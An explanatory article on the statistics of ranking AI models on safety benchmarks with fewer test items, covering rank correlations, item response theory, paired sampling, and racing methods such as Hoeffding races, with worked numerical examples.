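# Racing and successive halving for ranking models on safety: when a subset of test items keeps the order and when it reverses it

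## What does it mean to rank models' safety on fewer items?

A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of items (test prompts or tasks) with a rule for deciding which responses count as safe. The simplest way to compare AI models on a benchmark is to give every item to every model and rank the models by the share of items they handled safely. Larger benchmarks hold thousands of items, which makes this slow and expensive, so evaluators look for ways to get the same ranking with less testing. Some methods use only a small subset of the items. Others start with every model and drop those that do badly along the way. Racing drops a model once a statistical test shows it is behind, while successive halving drops the worse half of the remaining models after each round. These methods can avoid most of the testing, but they can also put two models in the wrong order, sometimes with no sign of the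 error in their results.

### The response matrix

Any such ranking is computed from a table with one row per model and one column per item. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls this table by its usual name, the response matrix. In the invented example below, which is small enough to check by hand, 1 marks a safe response and 0 an unsafe one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Safety score |
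|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/6 |

The last column is the safety score, which Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, define as the fraction of items a model handles safely. Sorting by it gives the full-benchmark ranking, A then B then C, and a cheap ranking is right or wrong by comparison with that one. (The full ranking could itself be a bad guide to how the models behave once people are using them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, concede this about their own shortened tests: reproducing a benchmark with fewer items is no evidence that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.)

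"Safe" here means safe by the benchmark's own scoring rule, and these rules differ between benchmarks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to grade each response to a risky request 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a 1, which means a refusal, counts towards the score, so an evasive half-answer gets no more credit than detailed instructions would. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a bioweapon, the correct answer is the unsafe one. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, so a refusal counts as a failure.

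Some items are more useful for ranking than others. All three models in the table pass item 1, so it adds the same amount to every score and can't affect the order. A does better than B on items 3 and 4, B does better than A on item 5, and they tie on the rest. An evaluator who kept only items 2, 5 and 6 would score B at 3/3, A at 2/3 and C at 1/3, and report B as the safest model. Of the twenty possible sets of three items, ten put A ahead of B, seven produce a tie, and three put B ahead.

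### What it costs to fill the table

Real response matrices are much larger. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts across 314 risk categories. Running them on 82 models produces about 467,000 responses, by Spagliardi and colleagues' count, and the grading model must then grade each one.

Agents cost more to test per cell because each item takes a long series of tool calls instead of one reply. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or under $2 a run, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. None of those benchmarks is mainly about safety, but the costs of a safety benchmark made of agent tasks would add up the same way. The $40,000 also covered very little repetition. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight repeats per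 cell would cost roughly $320,000.

*AutoformBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of formal mathematics, cost more, at $125,606 for 3,069 runs by nine models, or about $41 a run. Nearly a quarter of the money, $29,921, went on 59 tasks that none of the models solved. Removing those tasks would not change the models' order, but nobody could be sure which tasks they were until after paying for the runs.

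### Fewer items, or fewer models on the later items

An evaluator can leave cells of the table empty in two ways. The first is to delete columns, so that every model takes a shorter test. This test may be the same for all models or, in adaptive testing, the evaluator may choose each model's next item based on its answers so far. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, divide this approach into picking the subset and then predicting the full score from the responses to it. The second way, used in racing and successive halving, is to keep the whole list of items but stop filling in some models' rows partway along.

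*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing the next item and choosing which model to test on it as separate problems, and shows that the solutions can be combined. The combination can go wrong if, for example, the items run from hard to easy. A model that stopped early was tested only on hard items, so its average looks poor beside that of a model that went on to the easy ones. To correct this, the paper estimates a quality for each model and a difficulty for each item, predicts the missing scores, and averages over the same items for every model. Flash-HELM is a simpler combination, which Hugging Face describes as running all the models with little compute, then using more compute on the top candidates only.

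How much a missing cell matters depends on what the ranking is for. One evaluator may want only the safest model, perhaps to build a product on it, while another may want the least safe, to know where to intervene. A third may want a shortlist for closer testing, in any order, and a public leaderboard must rank all the models. The subset of items 2, 5 and 6 gave the order B, A, C, which gets the safest model wrong but correctly identifies the least safe one and a shortlist of two.

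Statisticians have studied the search for the safest model as best-arm identification, a problem named after the arms of slot machines. Each model is an arm, and testing it on one more item is a pull. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. The evaluator either fixes the budget of pulls and tries to minimize the chance of a mistake, or fixes the acceptable chance of a mistake and tries to minimize the number of pulls. Choosing a shortlist is studied separately as the problem of finding the *m* best arms, which *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) analyses in both versions.

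Whether to drop models early also depends on the goal. Zouhar and colleagues prove that, if every model's scores are equally noisy and the evaluator assigns a weight to getting each model's place right, the best plan gives each model a number of items proportional to the square root of its weight. With equal weights, every model gets the same number of items. Their result doesn't account for how far apart the models are, so it doesn't settle the question, but it seems right that elimination helps when the evaluator cares about one end of the list. Discarding the worse half in every round collects the least evidence about the least safe models, so an evaluator trying to find the least safe model should discard the safer half instead.

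### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Studies of evaluation on fewer items nearly always report success as a rank correlation, a single number for how closely the models' order on the subset matches their order on the full test. Two kinds of rank correlation are common.

Spearman's ρ starts from *d*, the difference between a model's place in one ranking and its place in the other. For *n* models without ties,

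ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's τ goes pair by pair. If the two rankings order *C* pairs the same way and *D* pairs in opposite ways, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, points out that (τ + 1)/2 is the probability that a randomly chosen pair is in the right order, so a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are. Spearman's ρ has no such direct interpretation, and it tends to be higher than τ for the same two rankings. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that ρ is also more sensitive to a model that lands far from its proper place, because it squares the differences in rank.

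Now take ten models, and suppose a cheap run swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the list. Every *d* is 1, so Σd² is 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/990, or about 0.94. Five of the 45 pairs are wrong, so τ = (40 − 5)/45, or about 0.78. A ρ of 0.94 looks like near-perfect agreement. Yet not one model is in its right place, and the run has named the wrong model as safest and the wrong model as least safe. (The vocabulary can make this worse. Spagliardi and colleagues call their ρ "Agreement" and write a ρ of 0.90 as 90% Agreement, which is easy to misread as 90% of pairs.)

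Neither coefficient depends on where in the ranking the errors occur. If the safest of ten models falls to fourth place and the rest keep their order, ρ is 0.93. ρ is also 0.93 if the least safe model rises to seventh, though the two mistakes could have very different consequences. For this reason, Zouhar and colleagues use a weighted version of τ that puts most of the weight on the top places.

τ also doesn't reflect the size of the gap between two models. Swapping a near tie, meaning two models within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark, lowers τ by as much as swapping a pair twenty points apart. τ also depends heavily on which models are in the pool. Zeng and colleagues found refusal rates ranging from 15% to 89% among 22 models. Almost any test will order most pairs correctly in a group that spread out, so the resulting high correlation is of little use to someone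 choosing between the top two.

Published results have the same features. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes inside companies, reports a ρ of 0.92 between the benchmark's ranking of 12 models and their ranking on real changes. One model ranked second on the benchmark but fifth on real changes, because the scores around fifth place were so close. Even large random subsets can put some models in the wrong order. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), random draws of 476 question pairs from a 790-pair truthfulness benchmark (60%) gave an average ρ of 0.96 and τ of 0.91 over 14 models. If ties are rare, that τ means about four of the 91 model pairs were in the wrong order.

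Getting the order right is still easier than getting the scores right. If the kept items are harder than the rest, every model's score falls, but their order may stay the same. In Ndzomga's tests on agent benchmarks, the fit between predicted and actual scores (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.90 at best when the test left out one agent at a time. It fell to 0.65 when the test left out all the agents that shared a scaffold (the software around the model), while the rank correlation (ρ) stayed at 0.90 or above.

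### The two-parameter model

Most methods for choosing informative items rest on item response theory (IRT), which came out of the testing of people. It predicts each cell of the response matrix from a property of the model and properties of the item. The standard version for safety work has two parameters per item:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

P(safe) is the probability that a given model responds safely to a given item. θ (theta) is the model's latent safety ability, which can't be observed directly and is inferred from the model's responses. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the probability of a safe response changes around that point. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

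On an item with *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, a model with θ = 1 passes with probability 0.88 and a less safe model with θ = −1 passes with probability 0.12, so one response from each will usually tell them apart. If *a* is 0.5 instead, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the item is not much better than a coin toss for ranking them. An item with *a* = 2 but *b* = 6 is useless for this pair, since both will almost certainly fail it.

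Ranking models by θ can produce a different order from ranking them by safety score. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. In practice the two orders are close. With all the items in use, Spagliardi and colleagues found a ρ of 0.97 or higher between them on each of six safety benchmarks. The formula also gives each model only one θ, which assumes that safety is a single quantity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that assumption across eight safety benchmarks and found that one common factor explained just 47% of the variation in the models' abilities.

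### Two kinds of reversal

A chance reversal occurs when a random subset is too small and happens to put two models in the wrong order. These reversals become rarer as the evaluator adds random items. If the order is wrong because the kept items favour one of the two models, the reversal is systematic, and adding items of the same mix makes it more certain.

A reversal of either kind is silent when the scores and error bars from the run on fewer items give no sign of it. Error bars usually help with a chance reversal, because with few items they are wide and overlap, and a careful reader will treat the order as unsettled. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they typically report point estimates without confidence intervals.

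Reporting error bars doesn't help with a systematic reversal. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items and an evaluator keeps 400 of one kind. Model B passes 90% of them and model A passes 80%. The 95% error bars are about three points either side for B and four for A, so they don't overlap, and B looks clearly safer. On the 1,600 items that the evaluator left out, A passes 90% and B passes 80%, so A leads by 88% to 82% over the whole benchmark. The error bars are correct for items like the 400, but adding another 400 of the same kind would narrow them and leave the models in the wrong order.

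## How many random items does it take to put two models in the right order?

A short calculation gives the odds of a chance reversal for any pair of models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and model A scores 95% on it while model B scores 93%. Their responses fall into four groups:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 910 | 40 |
| A unsafe | 20 | 30 |

### Only disagreements count

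The models agree on 940 items, which can't affect their order, so A's lead comes from the other 60. Only A is safe on 40 of these, a share *p* = 0.04 of the benchmark, and only B is safe on the remaining 20, a share *q* = 0.02.

Give each item a value *D*: +1 if only A is safe, −1 if only B is, and 0 if they agree. The average of *D* is *p* − *q*, which is the gap of two percentage points. The average of *D*² is *p* + *q*, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of *D* is therefore

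σ² = p + q − (p − q)² = 0.06 − 0.0004 = 0.0596.

If the evaluator drew *n* items from an endless supply, the measured gap would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of σ/√n. But a benchmark has a finite number of items, *N*, and the evaluator never draws the same one twice. A large subset leaves little out, and a subset of all *N* items leaves out nothing. The variance shrinks accordingly:

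SE = √[ (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1) ].

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same correction to paired differences. The correction lowers the standard error by 5% when the subset is a tenth of the benchmark and by 29% when it is half.

With 100 items, the standard error is 2.3 points, which is more than the gap itself. The measured gap roughly follows a bell curve, so the chance that it has the wrong sign is about

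P(wrong order) ≈ Φ(−(p − q)/SE),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For 100 items this is Φ(−0.86), or about 19%. Getting it down to 5% takes 288 items. (Without the correction for a finite benchmark, the answer would be 403.)

The 19% figure comes from a bell curve, which does not allow for exact ties and in effect counts half of them as errors. With 100 items, the exact probabilities are 13.6% that B comes out ahead and 12.2% that the models tie. The 19% is right for an evaluator who breaks ties with a coin toss, but one who treats a tie as a failure will fail about 26% of the time. With 288 items, roughly 4% of subsets reverse the pair and 3% produce a tie.

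These results depend on how many failures the two models share, as well as on the gap. If B failed every item that A failed, plus 20 more, then *q* would be zero and no subset could put B ahead, though about 12% of 100-item subsets would produce a tie. If the two models never failed the same item, *p* would be 0.07 and *q* 0.05, and the error would rise to 27% with the same two-point gap.

### Giving both models the same items

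All of this assumes that A and B take the same 100 items. If the evaluator draws a separate random sample for each model, the items on which the models agree no longer cancel out, and one model may get a harder test by chance. The variance per item becomes the sum of the two models' variances, 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.1126, nearly double the variance with shared items.

| Items per model | Wrong order, shared items | Wrong order, separate samples |
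|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 19.4% | 26.5% |
| 200 | 9.8% | 17.3% |
| 288 | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 3.0% |

These figures again use the normal approximation and count each tie as half a reversal. With a separate sample of 100 items for each model, the exact probabilities are 21.5% for a reversal and 10.4% for a tie. Reducing the chance of a wrong order to 5% takes about 433 items per model.

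The reduction is similar for real models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of results from five open-weight models on four capability benchmarks. Testing both models on the same items reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Random Is Almost Enough?* why a random subset can estimate scores badly and still order models well. A subset that happens to be hard lowers every model's score together, which they call the common shift. This shift occasionally causes large errors in the scores, and testing more models doesn't average it away. It doesn't affect the ranking, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Under their simplified model, when the tested models respond more similarly, the common shift is larger and the error in the gap between their scores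 is smaller.

The paper's own method, BestRand, draws several random subsets and keeps the one on which a few probe models that take little compute to run score closest to their average on a larger pool. With a tenth of the items, it cut the average score error on 44 text benchmarks from 3.17 points to 2.67. It may improve the order less than the scores, because it mainly reduces the error that shifts all models' scores together, which doesn't change their order.

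When two models share items, overlapping error bars also don't necessarily mean that their order is unsettled. On all 1,000 items, A's 95% interval runs from 93.6% to 96.4% and B's from 91.4% to 94.6%, but the interval for the gap, computed from the item-by-item differences, runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points and excludes zero.

### When the full benchmark is also a sample

An interval around a gap measured on all 1,000 items makes sense only if those items stand for a larger supply of possible items, which is how *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them. The finite-benchmark correction then no longer applies, because the evaluator is trying to find the models' order on that larger supply rather than on these 1,000 items.

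Kotawala sets a harder target, calling a gap resolved if the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time in a test with a 5% false-positive rate. That takes about 7.85σ²/(p − q)² items, or 1,170 in the worked case. In that case, 288 items are enough to match the full-benchmark order with a 5% risk of error, but the full benchmark is slightly too small to meet Kotawala's standard.

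Some published leaderboards fall further short. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for routing requests, uses a stricter 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, the smallest detectable gap is about 3.42√(d/n), where *d* is the share of items on which two systems disagree and *n* is the number of items. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the 322 items on average, so the smallest detectable gap among them is about 3.6 points, while the largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points.

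One hundred items can also be too few to order two frontier models with confidence. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points on 100 shared coding tasks, scoring higher on 53 and lower on 41. The 95% interval for the gap, −1.4 to 9.7 points, includes zero.

### More models, more near ties

The number of pairs in a ranking grows roughly with the square of the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Most of those pairs are easy. To see where the errors come from, take 11 models spaced one point apart, from 85% to 95%, and suppose that in every pair the worse model alone is safe on 2% of the items. With 100 shared items out of 1,000, the same formula gives:

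| Gap | Pairs | Chance of wrong order | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 2 points | 9 | 19% | 1.7 |
| 3 points | 8 | 11% | 0.9 |
| 4 points | 7 | 7% | 0.5 |
| 5 points | 6 | 4% | 0.2 |
| 6 to 10 points | 15 | about 2% or less | 0.2 |

The subset gets nearly seven of the 55 pairs wrong on average. The ten near ties account for almost half of those errors, and all pairs within two points account for almost three quarters. Adding models to the same range creates more near ties, and so more errors. With 21 models half a point apart, there are 39 near ties instead of 10.

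Measurements on real response matrices follow this pattern. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often a small subset puts two models in the same order as the full benchmark, given the gap between their scores. For models two points apart on MMLU-Pro, a large test of academic knowledge, no method of choosing ten items matched the full benchmark's order more than 65% of the time, while 500 randomly sampled items matched it more than 90% of the time. Yauney et al. suggest about 250 items for models that are fairly close, and at that size random sampling did about as well as the more sophisticated methods.

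Their case study of 32 models, all with 8 billion parameters, is closer to what an evaluator with a shortlist faces. About half of the pairs were within five points of each other. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least five points to order a pair correctly 80% of the time. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of two points, and 21% of the pairs were within two points of each other.

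Two models with nearly tied scores can switch order even when the evaluator keeps half the benchmark. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) drew random subsets of half the items from each of five capability benchmarks, holding the mix of subjects and difficulty fixed. The share of near-tied pairs that the typical subset reversed ranged from 11% on HellaSwag to 35% on WinoGrande.

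An evaluator making claims about many pairs of models also needs a stricter test for each pair, because with enough pairs, some will look different by luck. Guarding against even one false claim among Kotawala's 40 pairs roughly doubles the number of items each pair needs and raises the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. All seven pairs with scores within two points of each other were unresolved before this adjustment.

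Such a ranking is more honest if it gives each model a range of places. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build these ranges by counting the paired comparisons that remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. If three of 20 models are significantly better than model C and ten are significantly worse, C's range is fourth to tenth.

### Similar items count for less

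The formula for the standard error assumes that the evaluator draws items one by one from the whole benchmark. It can be cheaper to draw them in groups, for instance when many agent tasks share one software environment. Items in a group tend to go the same way, so each extra one adds less information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of items per group and ρ is now the correlation between items in the same group (not the rank correlation of the previous section). Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

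Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school mathematics problems made by changing the details of a template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With a ρ of 0.74, the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The ordinary error bars did not widen to reflect this, so the share of them that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

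Templates are an extreme case. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Qiu's figures are for one model's score. A comparison of two models depends on the correlation between the differences *D* within a group, which is often much smaller because a hard group is hard for both models. Suppose the benchmark in the worked example consists of 200 templates with five variants each, and the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.3. Drawing 20 whole templates still gives 100 items, but the design effect is 2.2 and the chance of the wrong order rises from 19% to about 28%.

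Even a tiny correlation matters if the groups are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro into their 14 subjects and looked at neighbouring models in the top ten. The fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent items would have resolved them. Because the lead came mostly from particular subjects, the requirement rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Across the nine neighbouring pairs, the number unresolved went from four to six. (This is about whether the order would hold on new subjects. An evaluator who draws single items at random from all of MMLU-Pro, and only wants to match its own ranking, doesn't pay this penalty.)

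### Asking the same question again

So far each cell of the response matrix has been a fixed 0 or 1, but a model may refuse a harmful request on one run and comply on the next. Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of items and a part from this randomness in the outputs. Averaging *K* responses per item divides the variance from output randomness by *K* but doesn't change the variance from the choice of items.

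Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured item noise and output noise for a very large number of model pairs and found that output noise is usually larger when both models answer the same items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to be about 11 points apart for the difference to be significant with separate samples, and about 8 with shared items. Averaging many outputs as well lowered this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the balance could be different for refusals. Lowering the sampling temperature also makes outputs less random, but Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can turn output noise into item noise, which averaging outputs can't remove.

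Money is better spent on new items than on repeats while unused items remain. Suppose half of the variance in the worked case comes from the outputs, and the goal is to order the models by their average scores over many runs. One response to each of 100 items gives the wrong order about 20% of the time. Five responses to each of those items reduce this to 13%, while one response to each of 500 different items, the same total number of responses, reduces it to about 2%. Repeating becomes worthwhile when the benchmark has run out of items, or when a new item costs much more to set up than another run of an old one.

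All these sample sizes also assume that the evaluator fixes *n* in advance. Checking after every item and stopping when the gap looks convincing produces more errors, so racing needs special stopping rules.

### Widening the gap with hints

When two models' scores are very close, an evaluator can try to widen the gap instead of measuring it more precisely. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) do this for models that fail almost every problem. They put the start of a correct solution in the prompt, which makes each problem easier and spreads out the models' scores.

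The same formula shows why this could work. The number of items needed is proportional to σ²/(p − q)². Suppose two models score 0.8% and 0.3% and never solve the same problem. The ratio is then about 440. If hints raise the scores to 30% and 20%, and the models disagree on 30% of the problems, the ratio falls to 29. The variance rises about 26-fold, but the squared gap rises 400-fold, so the evaluator needs about a fifteenth as many items.

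The experiment used two sets of seven nearly indistinguishable models. Their true scores ran from 0.06% to 0.81% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 1.7% to 3.0% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. To establish the true order, the researchers sampled 4,096 unhinted answers per problem on AIME and 1,024 on the exam. Ranking the models by one hinted answer per problem instead of one unhinted answer raised Kendall's τ by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on the exam. Matching the hinted ranking took about five unhinted answers per problem on AIME and six on the exam.

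The method assumes that hints don't change the order of the models, which is only approximately true. A model that is good at finishing other people's solutions may not be the best at starting its own. The best amount of help differed between benchmarks. On AIME, agreement with the true order peaked when the prompt contained 70% of the solution and dropped sharply when it contained all of it, while on the exam the full solution worked best. An evaluator with a new benchmark wouldn't know how much of the solution to include, so the researchers mix several hint levels.

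If hints change the order of the models, more hinted answers won't correct this bias, though they would correct a chance reversal. The combined ranking uses one hinted answer per problem and a growing number of unhinted ones, which gain weight as their number grows until they largely determine the order. It therefore converges on the unhinted ranking whether or not the hints kept the order, so its good results with large budgets aren't evidence that the hints kept it.

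The researchers haven't tried hints on safety benchmarks, though they suggest them for expensive agent tests. Among safety benchmarks, hints would probably best suit a test of dangerous capabilities that most models still fail, where part of a successful attack could serve as the hint. Models A and B already pass more than nine items in ten, so making the items easier would push both scores towards 100% and shrink the gap. Widening the gap would take harder items, and those too would have to keep the models in the same order.

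## How does racing decide when to drop a model?

An evaluator who fixes the number of test items in advance must choose enough to separate the closest pair of models, and then run every model on all of them, even one that was plainly behind after fifty. Racing avoids these extra runs by checking the scores as they arrive and dropping a model once the evidence against it is strong enough. Deciding how strong that evidence must be is hard, because a rule that checks hundreds of times has hundreds of chances to drop the wrong model.

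### The Hoeffding race

The original method comes from Maron and Moore's *Hoeffding Races* (1993). They used it to choose among prediction algorithms by error rate, but it works the same way for safety scores:

1. Draw a random item and give it to every model still in the race.
2. Update each model's average score.
3. Put an interval around each average, wide enough that it very probably contains the model's score on the whole benchmark.
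4. Find the interval with the highest lower end, and drop every model whose upper end is below it.
5. Repeat until one model is left or the items run out.

A model therefore leaves the race when its best plausible score is below the leader's worst. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after *n* items extends this far on either side of the average:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

δ is the chance that the interval misses the true score. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the scores lie within a known range and are drawn independently at random.

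That δ covers one model at one check. A race with *m* models and *N* items computes *m* × *N* intervals, and a single failed interval could eliminate the safest model. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so setting δ = Δ/(mN) keeps the total chance of error to at most Δ. With ten models, 1,000 items and a total error of 5%, δ is 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, and ln(2/δ) is 12.9.

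The resulting intervals are very wide, with a half-width of 25 percentage points after 100 items and still 8 points after all 1,000. The race can drop a model only when its interval no longer overlaps the leader's, so the leader must be ahead by twice the half-width, which is 16 points after all 1,000 items. The race can't drop a model before the 26th item, even if the leader has passed every item and the other model has failed every item.

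Dividing δ by 10,000 widens the interval less than one might expect, because the half-width depends on δ only through a logarithm. Without the division, the half-width at the end would be 4.3 points, so the correction slightly less than doubles it. Maron and Moore still call their bound "extremely pessimistic". Adding up the chances of error treats every check as a new chance to be wrong, although a model's average after 501 items is nearly the same as its average after 500.

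Their experiments show when a race is worth running. On a robot-control problem with 95 candidate algorithms and 972 test points, the race needed 15,637 evaluations instead of 92,340 and left six candidates. On a problem about billiard shots, 75 of the 95 candidates survived to the end and the race saved only 10% of the evaluations. In every case the survivors included the algorithm that full testing would have chosen. A race saves a lot when a few candidates are clearly better than the rest, and very little when they perform alike. (A survey of newer methods, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), likewise finds that the savings from stopping early depend on how difficult the comparison is.)

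Frontier models on an easy safety benchmark are more like the billiards problem. The 11 models in the previous section have scores spaced from only 85% to 95%, so a Hoeffding race over 1,000 items would probably drop none of them and require as many evaluations as the full benchmark.

### Intervals that use the variance

Hoeffding's formula gives the same width to a model that passes half its items as to one that passes nearly all of them, although the second model's average is much less noisy. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance in the observed scores instead. In the two-sided form that *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) writes out, the half-width is

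ε = s√( 2 ln(4/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores so far. The first term shrinks when the scores vary little. The second is the price of having to estimate the variance, and it falls quickly as *n* grows.

*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) reports that racing improves significantly when it uses this bound instead of Hoeffding's. But the improvement is modest on a benchmark of 1,000 items, where the final half-width for a model that scores 95% is 6.8 points instead of 8.0. After 100 items, the half-width is larger than Hoeffding's, at 43 points compared with 25, because the second term is still large.

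The evaluator can also put an interval around the paired difference between two models' scores, which Maron and Moore call blocking in *The Racing Algorithm* (1997). Pairing helps only when the bound uses the variance. It doesn't help with Hoeffding's formula, because a difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and this doubled range doubles the half-width. The leader still needs a lead of at least 16 points.

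Models A and B from the previous section score 95% and 93% and disagree on 6% of the items. In a race of ten such models, the lead needed to drop a model after 1,000 items would be about 14 points with separate empirical Bernstein intervals and about 11 with an interval around the paired difference. At the end of a 10,000-item benchmark, it would be 2.3 points with the paired interval and 5.5 with Hoeffding's.

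An evaluator who gives up the guarantee can get by with far fewer evaluations. In the same 1997 paper, Maron and Moore also ran races that assumed normally distributed errors and eliminated a model once its probability of being better fell below a threshold. Combined with blocking, this cut the evaluations on the billiards problem by a factor of 17, compared with 1.1 for the Hoeffding race. On a protein-structure problem the factor was 106 instead of 1.35, but the normal-error race ended with a slightly worse algorithm than full testing did. They warn that these races sometimes eliminate good models early, especially when the errors aren't normal.

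Safety scores of 0 and 1 are far from normally distributed early in a race. Suppose that A and B are equally safe and have disagreed on four of the first 50 items, with A safe on all four. A calculation that assumes a normal distribution puts the chance that B is the better model at about 2%. But four disagreements between equally safe models will all favour A one time in 16, or about 6%.

### Using the end of the benchmark

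The 16-point requirement applies even after all 1,000 items, when the evaluator knows every surviving model's exact full-benchmark score and therefore their order, because Hoeffding's interval still extends eight points either way. The formula remains valid when the evaluator never repeats an item, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains, but it doesn't correct for the benchmark being finite.

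Serfling's bound multiplies the half-width by √(1 − (n − 1)/N). Bardenet and Maillard (2013) later tightened this bound in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*. The table gives the number of items a race of ten models needs to drop a model that is a given distance behind, assuming the measured gap equals the true gap.

| Gap | Hoeffding | With Serfling's correction |
|---|---|---|
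| 50 points | 104 | 94 |
| 30 points | 287 | 224 |
| 20 points | 645 | 393 |
| 10 points | never | 722 |
| 5 points | never | 913 |
| 2 points | never | 986 |

The correction makes a real difference for gaps of ten or 20 points. For a two-point gap it saves 14 items out of 1,000.

### Checking after every item

Dividing δ among all the checks is crude but safe. An ordinary 95% interval, which leaves out this division, is much narrower, but its guarantee holds only for a number of items chosen in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that the guarantee can fail when the evaluator decides when to stop by looking at the results. An evaluator who stops as soon as the gap looks convincing will tend to stop when chance has exaggerated it.

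In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured the effect of repeated checking by simulating six equally accurate models on 2,000 items. They used standard paired tests, corrected for the number of pairs and set to a 5% error rate. With a single planned check, under 4% of runs produced a false claim about the order. With 200 checks, 30% of runs did with one test and 51% with another. Exact ties are the worst case. When the models were 0.4 points apart, the error rates were 5% and 12%.

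An evaluator can narrow the half-width by checking less often. With ten checks instead of 1,000, the final half-width of the Hoeffding race falls from 8.0 points to 6.4. The evaluator can also give later checks a smaller share of the allowed error, and then needn't decide in advance how long the race will last. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) does this in a race to find which language model another was derived from, scoring the candidates by how often their output matches. Its half-width after *t* prompts is √(ln(4t²/α)/(2t)). This allows an error of α/(2t²) at check *t*, and the total stays below α however long the race runs. For ten models and a total error of 5%, α is 0.005 per model and the half-width after 1,000 prompts is 10 points, two points wider than in the Hoeffding race with 1,000 checks.

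Newer methods avoid adding up the chance of error across checks. For a finite set of items, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct intervals that are all correct together with a chosen probability, however often the evaluator looks. Khosravi and Huo extend the idea to rankings by treating each comparison as a series of bets.

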